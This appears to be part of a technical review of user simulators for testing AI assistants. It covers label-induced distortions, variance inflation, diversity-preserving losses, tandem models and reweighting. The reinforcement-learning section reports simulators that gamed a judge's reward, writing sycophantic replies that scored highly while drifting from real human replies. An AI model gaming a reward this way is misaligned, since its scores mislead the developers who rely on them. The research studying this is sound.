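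### Longer conversations and more detailed requests

In the WildChat experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote three kinds of label from complete conversations. A persona-and-goal label covers how the user writes, what they want and what makes them lose patience. A cognitive profile covers traits such as expertise and decisiveness. A scenario label summarises the whole interaction, including how the request evolves, and explicitly describes the assistant's role and style.

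| Population | Turns | Words per turn | Highly detailed requests | Step-by-step refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.31 | 113.3 | 11.5% | 48.4% |
| SFT, cognitive profile | 5.19 | 95.1 | 14.1% | 29.1% |
| SFT, persona and goal | 6.01 | 84.9 | 24.6% | 27.7% |
| SFT, scenario | 7.37 | 81.4 | 24.5% | 28.7% |
| Prompted, scenario | 8.62 | 68.5 | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| Prompted, scenario, told to keep to four turns | 4.45 | 92.2 | 38.2% | 19.5% |
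| SFT, user state updated each turn | 4.78 | 109.5 | 21.1% | 30.2% |

The last row is one of the paper's repairs. It uses no information from later in the conversation.

Scenario labels made conversations 71% longer than human ones, whereas supervised fine-tuning without labels made them too short. When the comparison was repeated with a Qwen3 model, conversations from the labelled simulator were again long, averaging 6.92 turns. This is probably because the simulator keeps going until it has acted out everything in its label.

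The labels also reduced refinement by more than the table shows. Unlabelled SFT had a similar share, 32.3%, but far fewer opportunities to refine. By the same rough calculation as before, people refine their request at about 18% of opportunities, the unlabelled simulator at 14% and the scenario-labelled one at 5%.

The paper also attributes the detailed requests to look-ahead bias. In one of its examples, a real shopper first asks for a fashionable pair of winter boots and mentions the height only after seeing some. The label-trained simulator puts the whole label into its first message, asking for black, waterproof, durable, mid-calf boots under $150 for heavy snow.

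The excess of highly detailed opening requests is a real fault, but the theorem doesn't explain it. The first message comes before any reply, so the assistant can't have influenced it. If a perfectly trained simulator received labels in their original proportions, its opening messages would, on average, be detailed as often as people's are. The simulator with the updated state also wrote highly detailed requests in 21.1% of conversations, although it received no information from later turns. Simulators probably follow written descriptions too literally, since the prompted ones, which weren't trained on labels, wrote the most detailed requests.

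The four-turn limit rules out conversation length as the cause of the detail. The researchers used it to argue that the distortion is structural, but they applied the limit only to a prompted simulator, so it can't separate the effect of training on hindsight labels from the effect of a long description in the prompt.

All of these results are shifted averages, and they leave open whether the simulated users vary too much or too little.

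### What the adherence entropies measure

The paper's evidence about variety on WildChat is the entropy of the judge's label-matching scores, discussed earlier for prompted simulators. The table adds the label-trained simulators and gives the average match score, from 0 to 1, before each entropy.

| Label | Humans | Label-trained SFT | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona and goal | 0.89, entropy 1.04 | 0.77, entropy 1.65 | 0.96, entropy 0.73 |
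| Scenario | 0.92, entropy 0.75 | 0.82, entropy 1.34 | 0.85, entropy 0.93 |
| Cognitive profile | 0.72, entropy 1.10 | 0.56, entropy 1.28 | 0.90, entropy 0.64 |

Simulators trained on the labels had higher entropy than people for all three labels, while prompted simulators had lower entropy than people for two. At face value, this means training on labels produces too much variety.

The averages suggest that the differences in entropy come from how well each group matched its labels. In all six comparisons between a simulator and people, the group that matched its labels less well had the higher entropy. This includes the comparison with the prompted scenario simulator, which otherwise looks like an exception. Scores can vary little when matching is nearly perfect, but they spread out when a simulator follows some labels and not others. A simulator could therefore raise its entropy by following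 its instructions less reliably, without any change in how its users write.

Errors in the labels and the judging also matter. Real conversations scored only 0.72 against cognitive profiles that Gemini had written from those same conversations, and 0.58 with a second judge, GPT-5.6. Under both judges, prompted simulators matched these profiles much more closely than people did, which is good evidence that the simulators play their parts too consistently. Neither judge measured how much the users differed from one another.

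### Variance with unfamiliar shopping assistants

The ConvApparel experiment, with nine assistants for training and four unfamiliar ones for testing, gives better evidence about spread, because it measures the number of words users wrote. The unfamiliar assistants were a dry technical expert, a sympathetic listener, an extremely terse matchmaker and an enthusiastic rambler. These are the variance ratios for total user words, with 95% intervals in brackets:

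| Turns | Hindsight label | Label and assistant's instructions | Updated state | Updated state and assistant's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 (0.34–3.00) | 1.28 (0.99–1.69) | 1.14 (0.69–1.59) | 1.03 (0.81–1.38) |
| 3 | 2.36 (0.39–4.84) | 1.34 (1.08–1.71) | 1.15 (0.86–1.79) | 0.99 (0.91–1.19) |
| 4 | 3.52 (0.56–4.89) | 1.35 (0.92–2.02) | 1.29 (0.77–1.71) | 1.05 (0.74–1.52) |
| 5 | 4.89 (1.25–8.30) | 1.81 (0.80–3.37) | 1.35 (0.80–2.10) | 1.02 (0.59–1.90) |
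| 6 or more | 7.19 (1.18–16.27) | 2.14 (1.74–4.17) | 1.44 (0.52–5.65) | 1.07 (0.93–1.57) |

The label-trained simulator's ratio rises from 1.76 to 7.19, which is inflation, the opposite of diversity collapse. The intervals for two, three and four turns all include 1, so the evidence for inflation comes from conversations of five turns or more.

These ratios pool all four assistants, and the pooling hides a more complicated result:

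| Assistant | Mean total words, humans | Mean total words, simulated | Standard deviation, humans | Standard deviation, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical expert | 38.7 | 28.0 | 27 | 25 |
| Sympathetic listener | 41.1 | 48.5 | 34 | 57 |
| Terse matchmaker | 39.7 | 92.1 | 31 | 137 |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 41.3 | 29.8 | 38 | 29 |

The standard deviations are estimated from the confidence intervals around the means, assuming about 317 human and 1,000 simulated conversations per assistant. Based on these estimates, most of the excess variance probably comes from the terse matchmaker. The simulated users seem to have varied too little with the rambler.

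People wrote about the same amount whichever assistant they had, but the simulated users' average ranged from 28 to 92 words per turn depending on the assistant. Pooling conversations across assistants adds these differences to the variance. If the simulated users' average with each assistant were the same in conversations of every length, the differences would account for all of the excess variance at two turns, about half at four turns and just under a third at five.

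The paper also reports no results for unlabelled SFT with these four assistants, so some of the inflation could come from the assistants' unfamiliar replies rather than from the label. The simulators with an updated state talked to the same assistants and stayed much closer to human variance, which counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The researchers also estimated the theorem's weights directly. They trained two classifiers to predict the label from a partial conversation, one on conversations with the familiar assistants and the other on conversations with the new ones. Comparing the two predictions at each turn gives an estimate of ρₜ. For the label-trained simulator, the variance of the cumulative weight rose from 0.24 at two turns to 5.14 at five, and from 0.19 to 3.81 with Qwen3 simulators.

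This fits the theorem well, but two classifiers trained on different conversations will disagree somewhat by chance, and multiplying their errors over several turns also makes the variance grow. Training both on separate samples from the same assistants would show how much of the growth is noise.

### Frustration to order

The researchers then asked directly for frustrated users. They ran 500 conversations with each of the four assistants using the label "ends frustrated", and 500 with each of two profiles that don't specify the outcome. These are the shares of conversations in which the user became frustrated:

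| Assistant | Humans | Label "ends frustrated" | Average-patience profile | Low-patience profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Sympathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |

High rates are expected in the label column because the researchers had requested frustration, but the rates hardly depend on the assistant. The sympathetic listener annoyed the fewest people but has the highest simulated rate, although that difference is within the margin of error. A developer who improved an assistant's manner would see no benefit in this test.

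### Fixing traits before the conversation

The simplest fix is to use only information that existed before the conversation began, such as the user's age, experience or initial goal. The assistant can't have influenced any of it, so every fraction in the first formula becomes 1.

The paper uses the cognitive profile to test this idea. The profile distorted WildChat conversations less than the other labels did, and it brought the rates of complaints (4.5%, compared with 4.1% for people) and playfulness (6.1%, compared with 7.0%) closer to human rates than unlabelled SFT had. But Gemini inferred these profiles from complete conversations too, and they include the user's tone, with "Adversarial" and "Urgent" among the options. A user may have become adversarial because of something the assistant did. The results show that a label about traits distorts conversations less than one about events,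 but the paper doesn't test a label fixed in advance.

A proper test would need answers that people gave before the conversation started. Dou and colleagues had participants answer at least six questions about a document's content before working on it with an assistant.

After this repair, a developer can still request a novice but can no longer request a novice who gives up. Even the traits a developer can request may come through weakly, since the label-trained simulator's average match with its cognitive profiles was only 0.56.

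### Updating the user's state at each turn

Another repair replaces the fixed label with a description of the user's state that changes during the conversation. Before each message, the simulator writes a few words about the user's mood, mental effort and underlying intent, then writes a message that fits them. To create the training data, Gemini describes the user's state at each turn. These descriptions can be wrong, but they can't reveal what happens later because Gemini is given only the conversation up to that point.

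On WildChat, this simulator came closer to the human number of turns and words per turn than any of the label-trained simulators did. The paper's claim that it "resolves these distortions" is too strong. Its simulated users refined their requests in 30.2% of conversations, compared with 48.4% for people, and left the task unresolved in 76.8%, compared with 85.4% for people. Every other simulator in the experiment came closer to the human rate of unresolved tasks.

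The method tolerates errors in the state descriptions. When the researchers replaced 30% of the training states at random, the variance ratio at five turns rose from 1.02 to 1.26, still far below the label-trained simulator's 4.89.

The drawback is that developers can't steer the conversation, because the simulator writes each new state itself. The paper's solution is to fix the starting mood and the rules for how it changes in advance. The two profiles in the frustration experiment work this way. Under the low-patience profile, for example, repeated misunderstandings or long-winded replies quickly use up the user's patience.

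With the average-patience profile, frustration was slightly above the human rate for every assistant, though within the margin of error. With the low-patience profile, there was much more frustration with the technical expert than with the sympathetic listener. That looks sensible, but the study had no group of impatient people to compare it with. A developer who needs a certain number of frustrated users also has to find rules that produce them, and those rules may need to differ between assistants.

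### Including the assistant's instructions

The remaining fix keeps the hindsight label and adds the assistant's instructions to the simulator's prompt. The simulator can then learn that a user labelled "ends frustrated" behaves differently with a terse assistant than with a sympathetic one. This reduced the variance ratio for the longest conversations from 7.19 to 2.14, and the variance of the cumulative weight at five turns from 5.14 to 0.94.

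But this doesn't solve the shopping problem. Even with the information that the assistant always recommends the better product, a simulator will still buy only when its label is "purchase". To get the true purchase rate of 80%, developers would have to use that label 80% of the time, so they would need to know the rate before measuring it.

Developers also need access to the assistant's instructions. If a commercial system's instructions are secret, the paper suggests summarising the assistant's observed behaviour instead, but doesn't test this. The training data also covers only nine assistants, which is a small sample for learning how users respond to any set of instructions.

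Combining the updated state with the assistant's instructions gave the best results, with variance ratios between 0.99 and 1.07. For each of the four assistants, the simulator's average word count was within 0.4 words of the human average. This is closer than expected even for a perfect simulator, because two independent samples of this size would typically differ by one or two words. The result needs repeating with new assistants and new participants before developers rely on it.

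For a common outcome such as frustration, developers could instead run an unlabelled simulator with the new assistant and keep only the conversations that end that way. If 10% of conversations ended in frustration, they would need to run about ten for each one they kept. *Controllable User Simulation* found that such filtering failed for detailed personas, where the best of 512 attempts averaged a match score of only 0.34, compared with 0.77 for the label-trained simulator. Frustration is a much easier target than a full persona, and developers could also use the discarded conversations to measure how often the new assistant avoids it.

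## Restoring the missing variation

Making a simulator's output more varied is easy, but restoring the variety that people have, in the right proportions, is harder. How to restore it depends on why the simulator lost it, and most remedies address only one or two causes.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Tested on user simulators? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from a base model | Habits left over from assistant training | Yes, including fine-tuned ones |
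| Higher temperature | Probabilities that are too concentrated | Little published evidence |
| Diversity-preserving losses | Neglect of rare patterns, scarce data | No, only on general models |
| Learned descriptions of users | Missing information about the speaker | Yes, prompted ones |
| Attributes sampled from real conversations | Wrong proportions of each kind of user | Yes, prompted ones |
| Mixing simulators | Gaps peculiar to one model | Yes, mostly prompted ones |
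| Tandem models | Assistant habits, and base models that wander | Yes, one message at a time |
| Reinforcement learning | Faults that remain after SFT | Yes, mostly one reply at a time |

### The starting model, the data and the temperature

The best evidence for starting from a base model is still UserLM, which wrote more varied opening messages when it was trained from one. Mehri and colleagues' comparison of 24 simulators adds preliminary evidence from prompted models. On writing tasks, the base version of Qwen3.5-4B had lower forward, backward and Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users than the post-trained version. However, Veyret and colleagues found the opposite after fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model, so developers should try both versions.

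No starting model will make up for training data that lack human variety. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe a month of trying to train on model-written replies to Reddit posts. Their reward, which measured similarity to the reference reply, rose steadily on 10,000 synthetic replies but barely moved on about 10,000 real ones. They also measured how probable the replies were under an open model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini's replies fell in the same narrow, high-probability range as Qwen's own, while human replies spread much more widely. A simulator can therefore do well on synthetic data without learning how people vary.

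Raising the temperature is the cheapest remedy, and it works if the only fault is that the simulator favours common messages too strongly. It can't bring back behaviour that the simulator has lost entirely, as in this constructed example:

| Message type | Humans | Collapsed simulator | Same simulator at temperature 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a request | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Asks a follow-up | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
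| Corrects the assistant | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Complains | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

The higher temperature lowers the collision ratio from 1.38 to 1.01. By that measure the simulator is now as varied as people, but it still never complains. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) argues that a higher temperature doesn't specify what should vary, how often, or in which combinations. It also acts on every token, so it produces more wrong words and broken sentences along with any unusual users.

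### Losses that preserve diversity

Several research groups have replaced the cross-entropy loss with one meant to keep more variety. Klypa and Cherednichenko compare four. GEM, short for game-theoretic entropy maximisation, is meant to limit forgetting. They prove that it has the same gradient as cross-entropy applied to a sharpened copy of the model's distribution:

−β log p_β(u), where p_β(u) ∝ p(u)^(1/β)

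β is between 0 and 1. Training fits the sharpened copy to the data, which leaves the model's own distribution flatter than the data.

Focal loss gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well:

−(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 2, a token with a probability of 0.1 has about 40 times as much influence on training as one with a probability of 0.9. Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, TOFU, combines this weighting with GEM. The remaining loss, λ-PR, has a parameter that sets the trade-off between quality and diversity.

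These are the results for the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on short writing instructions. Lower Self-BLEU means less repetition, and an LLM judge scored quality from 0 to 5.

| Training | Self-BLEU | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 2.9 | 2.0 |

TOFU recovered about three quarters of the variety lost under cross-entropy training, with little loss of quality. λ-PR made the answers more varied than the base model's but halved their quality, which is consistent with added noise.

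The mathematics results show a subtler version of the same problem. On the MinervaMath benchmark, TOFU raised the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at least once from 30.9% to 38.6%, while the average success rate barely changed. On a second benchmark, GSM8K, that share rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, but the model also gave many more wrong answers, and its average success rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%.

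Unlike cross-entropy, GEM and focal loss are not lowest when the model matches the human distribution, which is a problem for a user simulator. With β at 0.7, the value in GEM's official settings, a perfectly trained simulator of the people in the temperature example would complain in 6% of messages instead of 3% and correct the assistant in 12% instead of 7%. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that fine-tuning normally stops well short of this optimum. GEM may therefore offset some of the narrowing, but how close it comes to human variety will depend on how long training runs.

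Some new losses with other aims could make collapse worse. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) compares cross-entropy with six alternatives, including GEM. One of them, DFT, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token. A simulator trained to the optimum of this loss would always choose the most common option, so it would only ever state requests. Another, EAFT, reduces the weight of tokens that contradict a confident prediction. This may protect an assistant from noisy examples, but it can also reduce the weight of a user's odd spelling or abrupt change of subject.

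*SED-SFT* encourages uncertainty only at selected tokens, based on how much room they leave for alternatives. This should do less damage than raising uncertainty everywhere. Its tests cover eight mathematics benchmarks, where it improved results after later reinforcement learning by an average of 1.2 to 2.1 points.

None of this shows that the losses help user simulators. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same model on the same user messages with each loss, then compare the resulting simulators with held-out users.

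### Giving the simulator a particular user

If a simulator produces generic users because it has too little information about the person, a better description may help. In their work on user representations, Mehri and colleagues improve a description by repeatedly simulating the user and revising the text. Doing this for every user takes a lot of computation, so they also trained a model, UserRepGen-4B, to write the improved version directly from the original conversation. During training, two small simulators, which stayed unchanged, played the user described in each draft, and judges explained what the draft had left out.

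After training on 3,200 conversations, the model wrote more concrete descriptions. For example, it described how a user reveals requirements instead of calling the user "goal-oriented". Simulations based on its descriptions scored 4.95 out of 10 for fidelity to the original user, compared with 3.41 before training and 3.90 with descriptions by GPT-5.5. Reinforcement learning on the fidelity score alone reached only 3.57, perhaps because a score doesn't indicate what is missing.

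Mehri and colleagues then compared 700 original conversations with 700 simulated ones as populations, using GPT-5.4 mini as the simulator. Lower is better for both measures, and Self-BLEU here runs from 0 to 1.

| Descriptions written by | JS, task only | JS, task and behaviour | Self-BLEU, task only | Self-BLEU, task and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.389 | 0.315 | 0.257 | 0.227 |
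| UserRepGen-4B | 0.354 | 0.273 | 0.246 | 0.192 |

Describing behaviour as well as the task brought the simulated population closer to the original and made the simulated conversations less alike. How close it came is unclear, because the comparison sorted only 1,400 conversations into 500 clusters. If the clusters were equally common, two independent samples of 700 conversations from the same population would have a JS divergence of roughly 0.2 by chance. Also, 200 of the 700 "original" conversations came from datasets of simulated users.

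The descriptions also came from the conversations that the simulator was trying to reproduce, which raises the same problem as other hindsight labels. A better test used 147 people with at least two conversations each. For every trained version of the model, a description from one conversation helped the simulator imitate the same person on a different task more than a random stranger's description did, but the advantage was modest. Even the stranger's description was much better than none, so much of the benefit comes from telling a simulator how real users behave in general.

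Triaridis and colleagues start from the population instead of the individual. In their method, Mine–Sample–Render, a language model compares small groups of real conversations and lists the attributes on which users differ. The method then labels the conversations with these attributes, estimates how often they occur together, samples a combination and instructs the simulator to follow it. This addresses proportions directly, because each kind of user is sampled according to its estimated frequency in the real conversations.

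They used the clustering procedure of Mehri and colleagues to extract 84 attributes from 600 real coding conversations, then tested the method on a separate 5,000. For comparison, they selected personas suited to coding from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented characters, and gave them to the same simulators.

| Simulator | JS: prompt only | JS: invented persona | JS: sampled attributes | Coverage: prompt only | Coverage: invented persona | Coverage: sampled attributes |
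|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.517 | 0.537 | 0.309 | 63% | 59% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.366 | 30% | 26% | 73% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.609 | 0.606 | 0.298 | 39% | 42% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.587 | 0.616 | 0.532 | 46% | 40% | 56% |

The invented personas mostly made things worse. A simulator can play a nurse in one conversation and a retired engineer in the next and still ask for code in the same way. The sampled attributes helped every simulator, but they helped GPT-5-mini much less than the others, so the simulator has to be able to act on them.

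Coverage here is the share of human clusters with at least one simulated user, and random behaviour could also raise it. Backward KL is better evidence because it penalises behaviour that simulators show more often than people do. It also fell for every simulator, from 0.527 to 0.327 for GPT-5.5. However, these simulators started far from human behaviour. In the earlier comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 0.248 on coding with an ordinary prompt and a different assistant, so the method may add less to a simulator with a better prompt.

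### Mixing simulators

If two simulators miss different kinds of user, combining them can fill some of the gaps. Mehri and colleagues tested this by choosing one of two simulators at random for each conversation. These are the JS divergences from real users on coding, with averages calculated from the separate scores.

| Pair | Better simulator alone | Average of the two | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
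| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.247 | 0.226 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.246 | 0.298 | 0.251 |
| Gemma 4 31B and UserLM-8b | 0.297 | 0.323 | 0.270 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.362 | 0.346 |

Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence from 0.246 to 0.226. This is a small gain, since two groups of real users differed by only 0.028, far less than 0.226. Gemma and Claude Haiku behave alike, and mixing them gave a worse result than using Gemma alone.

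Because JS divergence is convex, an even mixture of two simulators can't be further from people than the average of the two, provided the clusters stay the same. Some improvement on the average is therefore expected, and its size shows how well the two simulators complement each other. By that measure, UserLM-8b is the best simulator in the table to mix with another. Mixing it with Gemini or Gemma improved on the average by about 0.05, compared with 0.02 for Gemini and GPT-5.4. In the mixture with Gemini, UserLM's weaker score on coding cancelled the benefit, and an uneven mixture with less UserLM might do better. UserLM's contribution may be smaller on conversations outside its training data.

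The mixture of Gemini and UserLM also shows why one score isn't enough. Its forward KL was 0.016 lower than the better simulator's, which suggests better coverage, but its backward KL was 0.013 higher, which suggests lower precision.

Choosing the simulator once per conversation keeps each simulated user's style consistent. Switching simulators at every turn would produce equally varied messages overall, but each user's style would change during the conversation.

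### Tandem models

Base models write more varied messages than instruction-tuned models do, but they sometimes go off topic. Kang and colleagues address this with a tandem model, in which a base model proposes several possible next messages and an instruction-tuned model picks one and copies it word for word. This lets the instruction-tuned model filter the messages without changing their style.

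The table compares a 24-billion-parameter Mistral base model alone and paired with Qwen3-14B. The Vendi score measures variety among replies to the same history, and MAUVE measures overall similarity to human replies.

| Conversations | Vendi, base | Vendi, tandem | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, tandem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 5.98 | 5.06 | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| LMSYS (chatbot conversations) | 6.21 | 5.27 | 0.950 | 0.942 |
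| Reddit | 6.20 | 5.44 | 0.966 | 0.934 |
| Travel planning | 6.42 | 5.79 | 0.594 | 0.567 |
| Travel and restaurant bookings | 5.07 | 3.95 | 0.674 | 0.866 |

Selection narrows the output, lowering the Vendi score by 10% to 22%. On WildChat, though, the score stayed well above the 3.27 that Qwen3-14B got when it wrote the messages itself. Kang and colleagues describe the tandem's diversity as near that of the base model, but this somewhat overstates it for the bookings.

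The gains in accuracy are clearest in the bookings. The tandem's distance from people was 0.088 for single dialogue acts, compared with 0.181 for the base model, and 0.280 for sequences of three turns, compared with 0.330. MAUVE rose from 0.674 to 0.866. But when the base version of Qwen3-14B proposed the messages, MAUVE on the bookings fell from 0.712 to 0.403, so the benefit depends heavily on the pair of models.

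How much selection narrows the output depends on the rule. Suppose a tenth of the base model's messages are complaints and the selector always ranks complaints last. If it picks the best of five candidates, it will choose a complaint only when all five are complaints, or once in 100,000 messages. Kang and colleagues also describe a gentler rule, under which the selector takes the first candidate that meets a set of criteria. With enough candidates, the chance of choosing a message is then proportional to

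p(u) × a(u)

where p(u) is the base model's probability and a(u) is the chance that the selector accepts the message. If it accepts complaints half as often as other messages, they fall from 10% to about 5%.

The lower Vendi scores could therefore reflect either lost human variety or fewer irrelevant messages. We can't tell which from these data, because each history has only one human reply. A developer could find out by running the selector on real human messages, because any kind of message that it often rejects will become too rare in the simulator's output. Kang and colleagues tested single messages from base models without fine-tuning, but a fine-tuned simulator such as UserLM could also propose the candidates.

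### Reinforcement learning after SFT

Reinforcement learning lets a simulator write its own messages and rewards the good ones, so the result depends on what the reward measures. Rewarding similarity to the recorded reply can cause collapse even when the judge is perfect. Suppose the simulator in the temperature example earns one point whenever its message is the same type, out of the four, as the real user's. It would average 0.70 by only stating requests, but 0.54 by matching human proportions.

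Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the best distribution is

q(u) ∝ q₀(u) exp(r(u)/β)

where q₀ is the original distribution and r is the reward. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, used a β of 0.001 when they trained with a judge. At that strength, a reward advantage of only 0.01 would multiply the odds of one reply over another by about 22,000.

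They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on everyday conversations between two people. The judge rewarded replies for matching the meaning of the real reply and including all its information. They then measured the average log-probability each model gave to real human replies, where a value closer to zero is better.

| Training | Log-probability of human replies | How often people preferred the model's reply to the real one |
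|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| SFT | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Judge's reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Reasoning rewarded for predicting the real reply | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, while the model assigned less probability to real human replies. The model's own replies became long, over-accommodating and full of needless affirmation. Letting the model reason before replying made this worse, because it got better at writing replies that the judge scored highly.

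In the last version, the model also reasons before replying, but its reasoning is rewarded only if it makes the real reply more probable. This version gave the best predictions, so reasoning and reinforcement learning are not harmful in themselves. The preference test used only 100 samples, too few to separate this version from SFT. Gandhi and colleagues also began the judge training from an instruction-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the judge reward would damage a simulator already trained with SFT.

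Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, started from SFT. Their judge compares a real reply with a simulated one, using the person's earlier conversations as context, and scores from 1 to 7 which is more likely to be real. A simulated reply can therefore score well without repeating what the person said. They capped the score at 5 because, in early experiments, the simulator had learned to write replies that seemed more human than the real ones.

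In a test with 360 participants, people chose the simulated chat reply over the real one 57% of the time when the simulator had this training, compared with 49% when it had SFT alone. For Reddit comments the figures were 50% and 41%. A perfect imitation would win 50% of the time, so the chat result is less reassuring than it looks. Even when capped, the reward is higher if the simulated reply looks slightly more human than the real one than if the two tie, so a simulator could earn the higher reward by always writing the most typical human reply. Wang and colleagues scored replies one at a time, so we can't tell from their scores whether this happened. They did penalise replies much longer or shorter than the real one, which should help preserve variety in length.

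HumanLM was trained with reinforcement learning and scored well on coding in the comparison of 24 simulators, which shows that such training doesn't always ruin a simulator's population-level behaviour. However, there is no score from before the training, so its effect on HumanLM is unknown.

Developers can also reward the missing behaviour explicitly. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulators on 13 categories of realistic user behaviour. Compared with an otherwise identical training run, this raised scores on all three of its realism tests by 1.7 to 6.3 points. The simulators also scored 0.98 to 0.99 on neutral scenarios, so they had not become difficult without being instructed to be. Developers still have to decide how often each behaviour should occur.

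### Checking that the new variety is human

A remedy has recovered human variety only if coverage rises without a loss of precision, and if the differences between users last. Coverage is the share of human conversations in clusters that the simulator reaches, and precision is the share of simulated conversations in clusters that people reach. Developers can measure both with a fixed set of clusters and a group of held-out users, and should report them before and after the remedy. The samples should be the same size each time, because a larger sample reaches more clusters by chance. If coverage rises but precision falls by more than it varies between two groups of real users, at least some of the new variety is noise.

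To check whether differences last, developers can compare the variance of single messages with the variance of whole conversations. Let V₁ be the variance in words per message and V_T the variance in total words over T turns. If each user's messages vary independently around a personal average, the variance between users is

B = (V_T − T·V₁) / (T(T − 1))

The table applies this to the earlier population in which half the users always write 5 words and half always write 45, with four turns per conversation.

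| Population | V₁ | V₄ | Variance between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 400 | 6,400 | 400 |
| Collapsed: always 25 words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise: 5 or 45 words at random each turn | 400 | 1,600 | 0 |
| More noise: usually 5 words, but 105 in one message out of five | 1,600 | 6,400 | 0 |

The first noisy simulator matches people on single messages and the second matches them on conversation totals, but neither has lasting differences between users. Developers should run this check on conversations about the same task, because a demanding task can make every message longer and make the user seem wordy.

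A test from the work on user representations could be used for differences between users that should last from one conversation to the next. Mehri and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini one real conversation and four others, and asked which of the four came from the same person. It was right 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it was given UserRepGen-4B's descriptions instead of the conversations, it was right 51% of the time, which is only ten more people out of 147.

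The same test would work on simulated conversations. If the model can match simulated users only 25% of the time, they have no lasting identity. If it can match them far more often than it matches real people on the same tasks, the simulator is exaggerating users' traits.

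## Effects on testing and training assistants

Suppose an assistant succeeds with 90% of users who state their request clearly and 50% of users who are vague. If 40% of real users are vague, its true success rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. A simulator that makes only 10% of its users vague will give an estimate of 86%. Running more simulated conversations won't correct this estimate, because they will have the same wrong mix of users.

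Write p_g for a group's share of real users, q_g for its share of simulated users and s_g for the assistant's success rate with that group. The error in the measured success rate is then

Σ (q_g − p_g) s_g

With two groups, this is the missing share of vague users multiplied by the gap in success rates, or 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The error depends on the assistant, so it can reverse a ranking:

| Assistant | Clear users | Vague users | Real mix | Simulated mix |
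|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 74% | 86% |
| B | 85% | 75% | 81% | 84% |

Real users would do better with B, but A scores higher with the simulator. Too little variety can also make an assistant look worse than it is. If 90% of the simulated users were vague, A would score only 54%.

### Reweighting the simulated users

A developer who knows the real mix of users can correct the simulated success rate by weighting each simulated conversation by p_g/q_g, the user group's real share divided by its simulated share. In the example, clear users get a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and vague users get 0.4/0.1 = 4. Of 1,000 simulated conversations with assistant A, 810 with clear users and 50 with vague users succeed. The weighted total is 540 + 200 = 740, which gives the correct rate of 74%.

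Survey researchers call this post-stratification. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of 1,999 AI users, notes that it works only if the population shares are correct and no group's sample is too small. The survey weights its respondents to match AI users, because matching the general adult population would have added bias. A bank should likewise weight simulated users to match its own customers, not the people in WildChat.

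The corrected result is noisy when a group contains few simulated users. In the example, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 users drawn at random from the real mix. It would be over six points if only ten of the 1,000 simulated users were vague. Corrections can also increase error when the original estimate has little bias. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) compares seven estimators for panels of simulated consumers. In one test, the uncorrected average was almost unbiased and had a typical error of 0.031, while an estimator using inverse-probability weights had a typical error of 0.093.

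If the simulator produces no vague users, reweighting fails because the weight would be 0.4/0 and there are no conversations to apply it to. The developer knows only that the assistant succeeds with 90% of the other 60% of users, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 54% to 94%.

Reweighting also assumes that simulated vague users are as difficult as real ones. If the simulated users start vaguely but then answer every question patiently, assistant A might succeed with 80% of them. The reweighted rate would then be 86%, the same wrong figure as before. Using several simulators may not expose the problem, because models can agree when they share an error (*Wrong Together*, 2026). Only a test with real vague users can show whether the assumption holds.

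### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared an assistant's success rates with human and simulated customers. When 451 participants played the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the assistant, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, and its highest rate with any of them was 77.8%.

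The simulated customers made the assistant's work easier by giving more information at the start, cooperating when it made mistakes and rarely showing frustration. In one retail task, a return took three turns with GPT-4o as the customer and eight with a person who gave details only when asked.

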